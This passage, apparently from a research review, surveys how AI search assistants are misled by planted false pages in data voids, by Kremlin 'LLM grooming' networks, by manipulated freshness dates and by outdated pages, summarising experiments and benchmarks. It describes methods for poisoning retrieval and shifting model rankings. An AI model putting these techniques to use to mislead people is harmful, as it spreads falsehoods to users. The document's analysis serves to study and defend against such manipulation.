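Guerra and colleagues tested how assistants respond when someone has filled a void. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five types of void. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. For each claim, they published a single planted page (a false page that researchers use to measure its effect). They put 20 pages on a long-established site and 36 on new sites. Of those 36, 21 were moderately visible to search engines and 15 were barely visible.

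Before publication, the researchers had asked ChatGPT neutral questions about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to existing concepts. Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, collecting 504 answers.

The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The 15 least visible pages never appeared. For the other 41 the rate was 42.3%, and 33 of them appeared in at least one of their nine answers. The rates by assistant were:

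| Assistant | Established site (20 pages) | New sites, medium visibility (21 pages) | New sites, low visibility (15 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

The researchers found no large effect of the choice of assistant. The averages were close, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for the other two, but the assistants differed by type of site. Gemini used or linked to pages on the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, and those on moderately visible new sites a third as often. The statistical model did not include a term for combinations of assistant and site. Which assistant is safer may therefore depend on where the false page is, which a user cannot know in advance.

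The tone of the question made little difference. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones. The analysis rules out a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the average, but not smaller effects.

The type of void mattered more. Pooled across individual pages, the success rate was 49% for breaking news, 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. After adjustment for visibility and the other factors, the odds of success were 3.6 times the average for breaking news and 0.29 times the average for problematic queries. The other types did not differ reliably from the average. Breaking-news pages may have benefited from a recent date and a real event, and loaded questions may have made the assistants more cautious, but Guerra and colleagues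 did not test either explanation.

The 156 successes in this experiment consist of 144 answers that cited the page, five that used its content without a link and seven that only listed it among their sources. Content counted as used even if the answer expressed doubt about it, so an assistant that wrote "one site says this, but I found nothing to support it" would score the same as one that stated the claim as fact.

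Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or hedge. The remaining 109 make up 22% of all 504 answers, which is a better estimate of how often a reader might be misled. It may still be too high, because some pages mixed invented material with an accurate description of something real. One page, which appeared in six of its nine answers, described informed consent under a made-up name. A reader who took only the basic explanation from it would pick up the wrong term but no serious misunderstanding of the concept.

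Assistants warned that the evidence was thin in 41% of the relevant answers to sceptical questions, compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones.

The 31% rate does not carry over to everyday questions, because the researchers assumed that the user had already heard the claim and so included the invented term or premise in every question. When they added more of the page's vocabulary to the neutral questions, the rates rose from 29–32% to 38–39%. The experiment also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects. It shows that one page can be enough when reliable pages are missing, but not how much less successful the same page would be if they existed. Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would have to keep the subject constant, and that planting falsehoods about a subject such as vaccines would raise ethical problems.

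### Russian propaganda: flooding or gaps?

Outside the laboratory, the main dispute about data voids concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published a test of ten chatbots. The test used 15 false claims that the network had spread, according to the copy in the AI Incident Database. According to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%.

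NewsGuard attributes this to "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter models' training data or the search results that chatbots read. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, makes this case in *AI and Data Voids*. She quotes John Mark Dougan, whom she calls a Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow meeting that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In one of her examples, several chatbots repeated a Russian state media report that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had been killed in Ukraine. The Danish military says it has no such instructor. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data that developers can use to block false claims.

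Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found far lower rates a month later. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four of these 34 used the link to support the claim. Another ten said that reports conflicted, which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves, and most of the rest called the claim unverified or associated it with disinformation.

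NewsGuard had tested the same four products, so the choice of chatbots alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 33% and 5%, although versions of a chatbot can differ. The questions differed more than the chatbots did. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, as in "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company imitates three kinds of user, from curious citizens to malign actors trying to produce propaganda. A chatbot that correctly answers "no" to the Truth Social question may still write a false article on request.

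The wording of a question can affect which sources a chatbot cites. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and collected 300 answers. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

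The counting rules are also hard to compare. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or coding scheme, and that it mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's results do list debunking separately, but without the coding scheme, outsiders cannot check how it classified answers that repeat a claim while expressing some doubt.

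### How strong the evidence for gaps is

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids. Three of their 13 questions were broad ones on subjects the mainstream press has covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links came from answers to the other ten questions. The researchers took five of those from NewsGuard and modelled the other five on obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

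This pattern is what one would expect if gaps were the cause, but 416 answers make it look stronger than it is. Repeated answers to one question were nearly always alike, so the real comparison is between three questions and ten. Only five of those ten produced any Pravda links. If five of the 13 questions had produced links for reasons unrelated to coverage, the probability that all three broad ones would escape is

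(8 × 7 × 6) / (13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 0.20,

or about one in five. The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much, since Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and Grok the other six.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. Its false answers may have come from its training data, other websites or pages it did not cite, so data voids explain the links to Pravda sites better than they explain the false answers.

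Differences between languages also fit the idea of gaps in reliable material. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, languages in which reliable material is scarcer. Maristany de las Casas found only small differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have large news industries.

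Flooding and gaps are largely compatible explanations, because a network that publishes on everything will appear mainly where few others have written, whether or not it targets those places. Sadeghi herself says that chatbots answer reliably about well-documented events such as the Bucha massacre and have trouble where credible coverage is thin. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche subjects, while Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. Their objection concerns the network's intentions, but the agent encounters the same bad page whatever those intentions are.

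Neither study compared answers with and without search tools, so it is unclear whether the falsehoods reach answers through training data or through search. The pages can also affect answers indirectly through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have used Pravda sites as sources, and both model developers and search agents draw on Wikipedia. It is also unclear how often ordinary users ask such questions, and only the chatbot companies can measure this.

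### Later tests

Web access may have changed the results. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false claims in NewsGuard's regular audit rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, chatbots began to search the web for current events, and the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%. If they would have gotten 26% of the declined questions wrong too, then about half of the rise from 18% to 35% came from answering more questions and the rest from the higher error rate.

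More recent results are mixed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against state falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but still pushed back more often than not. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% debunked them.

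Questions that target data voids directly produced the highest figure. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. But they often repeated it without presenting it as true. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

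One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. This counts as repeating the claim, although it gives the reader the same information as a sparse list of search results would. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from "there is no evidence" to a plain yes.

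Most of the spread between these studies comes from what they asked and what they counted:

| Study | Questions | An answer counts if it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, in Gizmodo | 15 claims from the Pravda network | repeats the claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, broad and niche | supports the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | the same | links to a Pravda site | 8% |
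| Maristany de las Casas | neutral, biased and malicious questions | cites any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | claims by one sanctioned organisation | supports or amplifies the claim | about 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | known data voids | repeats the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Global Disinformation Index | the same | presents the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |

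How well a model resists propaganda from memory is a poor guide to how it will respond when a search finds few reliable pages. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models, and Claude models ranked highest, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. But the models had to answer without web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). A model can learn during training that a long-running narrative is false, but it won't have learned anything about a village that first appeared in the news last month.

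Blocking known propaganda sites does not solve this either. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few answers to show a difference. Similarly, Sadeghi noticed in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

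Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn the chatbot when a query leads to a data void, and work with news organisations to fill such gaps in advance. Guerra and colleagues also propose that assistants mark thinly supported claims, but they warn against dismissing everything that only one source reports. Such a rule would remove the planted pages about red aircraft, but it would also remove the parish council's fare table.

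## How ranking favours popular and recent pages

A correct bicycle fare in the parish council's PDF helps the agent only if the PDF ranks near the top of the search results, because the agent may be able to open only a few pages. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent news, allows five searches and five page visits per question in its standard setting.

Search engines rank pages mainly by relevance, but they also favour pages that many people already read and pages that look new.

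### Popularity and freshness signals

The best-known popularity signal is the link. PageRank, Google's original formula, counts each link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that many others link to. Engines can also use clicks and how widely other sites cover a subject. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that more than 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. A page that ranks low therefore attracts few visitors and few new links, which helps keep it low.

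A search tool can also learn this preference from its training data. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) describes a retriever that learned from the datasets cited in scientific papers. Such a retriever tends to favour popular datasets and may overlook suitable ones that no paper in its training data cites. The tool therefore has a language model rerank the top candidates by suitability. This can partly correct the bias, but the model can't recover a dataset that the retriever left out.

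Freshness signals include the publication date, the date of the last update and how often a page changes. They help with searches for prices and news, and some systems build them into an explicit recency formula. But a site can easily change its dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most page updates are minor and that fixing a typo can reset the "last updated" date. Some site owners do this deliberately to rank higher. A travel site with outdated ferry fares from 2023 could correct a comma and look newer than the council's PDF, which hasn't been edited because its fares are still right.

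### How a burst of coverage displaces a page

A page can fall in the rankings without changing. Suppose a search engine gives up to 60 points for relevance, 20 for popularity and 20 for freshness. The council's PDF gets 55 for relevance, 1 for popularity and 2 for freshness. Its total of 58 puts it first in a search for the bicycle fare, ahead of some travel guides with about 50.

Then the operator launches an electric ferry, and twenty news sites report on it. Their articles mention the island, the boat and its bicycle racks, but not the fare. Each article gets 35 + 12 + 20 = 67 points, so the PDF drops to twenty-first place, and an agent that reads only the first five or ten results will not see it. A few months later, each article's freshness score has fallen from 20 to 5 and its total to 52, so the PDF ranks first again. The agent can therefore answer the same question correctly in March,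 wrongly in June and correctly again in October.

Heavy coverage does not always include the answer either. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before their boxing match. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, stated that Paul had won. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said so. Google seems cautious about newly trending subjects. In the same study, it showed an AI Overview for only 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days, compared with 12.7% of those trending for longer.

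Agents' own queries can also favour recent pages. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) cites another company's research on three generations of ChatGPT between January and May 2026. Among ChatGPT Business runs that searched the web, the share with searches tied to the current year rose from 6% to 87%. This should make outdated years in queries less common, but it also helps pages that merely contain "2026".

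### False dates on real passages

Fang and colleagues tested whether language models favour newer text when they rerank search results. They used two public test collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations, with 53 queries from 2021 and 76 from 2022. For each query, a conventional word-matching method picked 100 passages. A model then ranked them by relevance, reading them in overlapping groups of ten so that a passage could move up from one group to the next.

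The researchers then added an artificial publication date to each passage in the model's own ranking. The first passage got 1 January 1926, the second got 1 January 1927, and so on to 1 January 2025 for the hundredth. The model ranked the dated passages again, with the same instruction to judge only relevance.

To measure the effect on the first K places, they defined the year shift as

YS(K) = (1/K) × Σ (y_after,i − y_before,i), for places i = 1 to K,

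where y_before,i is the year on the passage in place i before the second ranking and y_after,i is the year on the passage in that place afterwards. For example, take K = 3, with passages dated 1926, 1927 and 1928 in the first three places. Suppose the second ranking moves the passage dated 1931 from sixth place to first. The top three are now dated 1931, 1926 and 1927, so

YS(3) = [(1931 − 1926) + (1926 − 1927) + (1927 − 1928)] / 3 = (5 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 1.

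The top three have become one year newer on average.

In a second test, four of the models chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated as equally relevant. The researchers then dated the model's choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. The results were:

| Model | Year shift in top ten, 2021 collection | Year shift in top ten, 2022 collection | Largest move by one passage | Choices reversed |
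|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | 95 places | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 86 places | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | 79 places | not tested |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 93 places | 25.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 83 places | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 81 places | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 87 places | 8.9% |

All seven models moved passages with newer dates into the top ten, and within each family the larger models had smaller shifts in nearly every comparison. But even the larger models moved at least one passage by about 80 places. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-7B reversed fewer choices than LLaMA3-70B, which is ten times as large.

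### How much of the shift is due to the dates

The dates are one year apart from each rank to the next, so a year shift of 4.78 also means that the passages in the new top ten had originally ranked an average of 4.78 places lower than the original top ten. Reversing the list completely would give a shift of 90 years, and a random order would give about 45. Even for the most sensitive model, relevance therefore had much more influence than the dates.

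The design also exaggerates the effect, because the top ten starts with the ten oldest dates. Any passage that moves into it makes it newer, whatever the reason for the move. The bottom of the list also became older, which Fang and colleagues see as further evidence of recency bias, but a random reshuffle would do the same. They do not report a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much the models reorder a list on a second pass. The test on pairs has a similar weakness, because the old date always went to the passage the model had preferred. A reversal caused merely by the added text would therefore also count as recency bias.

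*The Silent Judge* (2025) avoids this problem by swapping the labels. Language models compared two answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then compared them again with the labels reversed. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points in favour of the newer label and Gemini's by 4. The models' explanations never mentioned the labels. These shifts suggest that Fang and colleagues were right about the direction of the bias, though their figures probably overstate its size.

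Preferring newer text is reasonable for questions about current fares, but less so for historical questions or when a page's date is false.

### Date labels and newer models

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the seven models in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the ranking experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent test concerns how models answer questions, not how they rank pages.

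In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. In one example, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question was about 16 July 2025, when the newer version was correct. Each version also had a collection date, which records when a tool fetched the page, not how old the text is. The researchers assigned 16 July to one version and 17 July to the other, then swapped the two dates.

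When the date in the question was on the older version, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a smaller set of 128 pages, telling the models not to choose by collection time made little difference.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on those 128 pages. Reasoning may be part of the explanation, because neither model can run without it, and switching it on reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the strongest current models would also be harder to mislead with false dates when ranking. The models in this test favoured labels that matched or were close to the date in the question, not simply the newest label. Developers may also choose a small, cheap model for reranking, because the reranker has to read many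 passages per query, and Fang and colleagues found the largest shifts in smaller models.

Models don't favour recent sources in every task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the scientific papers that six models cited with those that human authors cited. For citations that contrast one finding with another, GPT-5.1 chose papers 2.8 years older on average than the human authors did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose papers 3.1 years older.

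### The age of the pages that AI search cites

The model's preferences are harder to separate from the search engine's in public services, but their combined effect can be measured. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent Google and three AI services 100 requests for rankings of consumer electronics and 100 for rankings of cars. The median age of the electronics pages was 62 days for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 80 for GPT-4o and 90 for Perplexity, compared with 130 for Google. For cars, the AI services' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, and Google's was 493.

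The researchers could find a date for only 44% of Google's car pages and for 43% to 73% of those from the AI services. If the undated pages are older or newer than the rest, the real gap could be quite different. The researchers also took the dates from the pages themselves, so an old page with a new date would count as new. Car buyers often want newer sources, so the gap doesn't show that the AI services' answers were worse.

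### Which brands reach the results

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) examined popularity in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, using about 37,000 runs on a single day. They put 215 questions from buyers in 19 sectors to GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort. They then checked the search results and answers for 533 brands they had sorted into five tiers of prominence. Most runs used the search tool of the model's own provider, and the rest used an outside search service, either Exa or Brave.

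In the table, the rate per relevant question is for Claude at high effort with its own search tool. A question is relevant if it concerns the brand's sector. The recommendation rates cover all four configurations.

| Tier | Examples | Appears per relevant question | Appears at least once in all runs | Recommended when it appears | Share of appearing brands that only Exa or Brave found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
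| Category leaders | Salesforce, Datadog | 77% | 100% | 25–41% | 14% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 100% | 37–52% | 16% |
| Mid-market brands | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% | 34–40% | 38% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% | 25–36% | 60% |
| Regional brands | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% | 13–26% | 56% |

About half of the specialist and regional brands never appeared in the search results. When specialists did appear, the models recommended them about as often as the category leaders, so specialists lost out mainly in the search. The search tool made a large difference, since the providers' own tools never found 60% of the specialists that appeared at all. Even when regional brands appeared, the models recommended them less often.

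Jack and colleagues also ran 750 conversations in which a simulated buyer asked GPT-5.4-mini four questions. The follow-up questions mostly concerned brands named in the first answer, and hardly any new specialists appeared. An agent that bases each query on its earlier results may be limited by its first search in the same way.

The audit does not show that agents pass over better products. A British payroll program is a poor answer to a general question about payroll software, and regional brands appeared much more often when the question named their region. The tiers are also based partly on industry lists such as Gartner's rankings, and agents read similar lists, so some of the correlation results from how the tiers were made. The researchers work for Unusual, a company that focuses on marketing to AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

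### AI search often cites less popular sites

Several comparisons found that AI search cites lesser-known sites than Google does, so it does not simply amplify popularity. The largest, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), sent 55,936 queries to six AI services and to Google and Bing. The queries were trending keywords from July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and controversial questions from Quora.

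The AI services cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the traditional search engines listed 10.3 on their first page of results. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both kinds of search. The study compared the pooled citations of six AI services with only the first page of results from two engines, so some of the 37% may be on Google's second page.

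To measure popularity, the researchers used the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity, with 1 as the most popular. The median ranks of the sites were:

| Service | Median popularity rank |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Five of the six AI services cited less popular sites than Google did. Compared with Bing, three services cited more popular sites and three cited less popular ones. A high position in traditional search still seemed to help a site get cited. When an AI service and a traditional engine returned the same site for a query, it ranked first in the traditional results more often than in any other position.

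Measured popularity depends partly on the queries and methods. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. The median popularity rank of the sites was 2,352 for Google, compared with 746 in Zhang and colleagues' study, and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar. GPT-4o with an optional search tool had a median of 1,124, so it again cited more popular sites than Google. Of the sites Google's AI Overviews used, 27% did not appear in the top 100 ordinary results.

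The difference is clearest in the top source. Grossman and colleagues found that, across 7,439 queries, this was one of the 1,000 most popular sites in 52.7% of Google's ordinary results, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers. Gemini's share is lower partly because 21 large publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, block the crawler that gives it access to their content, and it never cited them. But both AI services still favoured less popular sites after the researchers adjusted for such blocking.

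Less popular sites are not necessarily less reliable. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026. Of the sites that AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, yet the cited sites were more credible on average than the first-page sites. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that the AI tools used slightly less credible sources than ordinary results did. Among sources with a credibility rating, 10.6% were rated medium or low in ordinary results, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers.

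These preferences can also change quickly. In one week of August 2026, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by between 86% and 95%, depending on who measured it, according to data that Finder and colleagues cite. At the same time, searches restricted to a named official site rose from almost none to about a quarter of ChatGPT's background searches. Such a search excludes more popular sites, but the agent must already know which site to search.

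### Popular subjects on unpopular sites

The findings on brands and on sites are compatible, because a site can be less popular than the subjects it covers. A review site with few visitors may list the same ten famous products as a large newspaper. An agent that cites the review site has used a less popular source but may still miss specialist brands. Similarly, an agent could read five obscure travel blogs about the new electric ferry without finding the council's fare table.

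The order of search results may also affect an agent's answers more on obscure subjects. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products or firms using short extracts from search results, then shuffled the extracts and asked again. For well-known subjects, such as family cars, each item moved by 2.30 places on average. For niche subjects, such as family law firms in Toronto, each moved by 4.15 places, probably because the model had learned too little about them to rank them consistently. When the researchers told the model to use only the extracts, the average move for niche subjects fell to 0.46 places. This instruction may make an agent less sensitive to the order of its results, but it can't help with pages that the search doesn't return.

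## What obsolete pages do to an answer

A search for the Saint Brannock bicycle fare may return an outdated fare table from 2023. An obsolete page usually looks as reliable as its replacement and can rank just as high.

### Why old pages persist

Many old pages stay online because nobody has a reason to remove them. Companies keep past press releases as a record, for example. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's own site once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article from the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

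Other old pages need to stay, because people also ask about the past. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), which covers French tax law, reports that an article of the law has about four versions on average, and one on tax-exempt income has 94. A system that held only the current texts gave the right article and value for 2.7% of questions about earlier dates, no better than a model without any documents. Some questions also don't state their date directly. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a Wimbledon final "in July of last year", which has a different answer each year.

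Correcting a page doesn't correct the copies kept by other websites and search services. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed test pages on their own servers and then asked AI services about them again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Websites can send an instruction called Cache-Control, which limits how long others may reuse a copy, but all three services largely ignored it. Even after OpenAI's service downloaded the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated.

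These delays hardly matter for a yearly fare table, but they do for a cancelled sailing. The services also cached errors. After a page returned a single error, Anthropic's service still treated it as broken up to about 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it, the longest delay they tested. A brief fault on the ferry operator's site could therefore leave an agent with only older pages from other sites.

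### Why similarity search cannot tell the versions apart

Suppose an old page contains the sentence "taking a bicycle to Saint Brannock costs £8" and a newer page has the same sentence with £11. If a user asks what it costs to take a bicycle there, both sentences match the question equally well, because they differ only in the price the user is asking for.

Searching by meaning instead of by matching words does little to separate outdated pages from current ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", the old and new versions match a question about it almost equally well. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, describe the same problem with two sentences about a company's revenue in 2021 and 2022. The sentences give different years and amounts, but their embeddings,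 the numerical representations used to compare meaning, are nearly identical.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated statement first. The test used 468 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team, and 995 short statements of their old and current values. Searching by meaning ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions, and searching by matching words did so for 59.2%. Neither method helped to identify the current version, since a random choice between about two versions of each fact would be outdated roughly half the time. The statements came from a simulated agent memory, and real web pages may contain more clues to their age.

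### How HoH tests outdated evidence

The main benchmark for this problem is HoH, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation". Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024.

A program first found about 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed between one month and the next. Most of these edits didn't change a fact, so simple rules removed spelling corrections, changed pronouns and common rewordings. A small language model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled pairs then removed most of the remaining edits that left the facts unchanged. In a test, it classified 96.8% of pairs correctly.

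For each of the roughly 134,000 remaining pairs, a larger model wrote a question with two conflicting answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new. For example, the answer to "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" was Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July one. After automatic quality checks, 96,124 questions remained.

The researchers also built a mock search engine with 219,463 documents, including current and past versions of the articles. When it ranked by relevance alone, a current document appeared in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. A formula that lowered the scores of older documents reduced the share for outdated documents to 50%, but it also reduced the share for current ones to 70%.

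For the main test, the researchers chose 10,000 questions and three models from 2024. The prompt included the current date and the date each document was last modified. In it, the researchers told each model to use the most up-to-date information and to reply "Unsure" if it wasn't sure.

### Scores and results

A correct answer scores 1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1. With c correct and w wrong answers to n questions, the average is

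score = (c − w) / n.

The score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, so declining a question scores higher than getting it wrong. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 10 and gets 30 wrong scores (60 − 30) / 100 = 0.30. A model that answers 30 correctly and declines the other 70 also scores 0.30.

In the full test with the search engine, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7%, Llama 3.1 8B 40.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B 29.9%. Ouyang and colleagues then chose the passages themselves to measure the effect of outdated ones. "Irrelevant" passages in the table resemble the question but don't contain the answer. The scores, in per cent, were:

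| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and two irrelevant | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Current, outdated and one irrelevant, most relevant first | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| The same three, newest first | 79.5 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| The same three, oldest first | 54.0 | 40.5 | 52.2 |
| Outdated and two irrelevant | −67.1 | −64.9 | −60.7 |
| None | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |

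The paper reports that an outdated passage beside the current one lowers performance by at least 20%. When the most relevant passage came first, replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the models' scores by 22 to 39 points. The drop depended heavily on the order of the passages. When the newest came first, Llama 70B lost only about 9 points but Qwen lost 66, so a fixed order can't solve the problem for every model.

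On a sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Llama 70B. It scored 88.4% when given the current passage and two irrelevant ones, and 63.3% when an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

### Outdated evidence alone

All three models did worse with outdated evidence than with none. Without any documents, Qwen declined to answer 97% of the questions and answered 2% wrongly. Given an outdated passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 69% wrongly. For Llama 70B, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 81%.

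This is a danger for an agent that finds only the old fare table, but the test makes the models' answers look somewhat less reasonable than they were. The outdated passages were at most a few months old, and nothing in them indicated that the fact had changed. A person who read that Lord de Mauley was Master of the Horse in June would probably still name him if asked in November. A good answer would add "as of June", but the prompt asked for as few words as possible.

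HoH also simplifies the web. Its outdated documents are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they closely resemble the current ones, whereas old web pages come from many sources and vary more. Its scores are out of date too, because developers have replaced all four models. No one seems to have repeated HoH on the leading models of late 2026, but several newer studies test parts of it.

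### Old and new statements together

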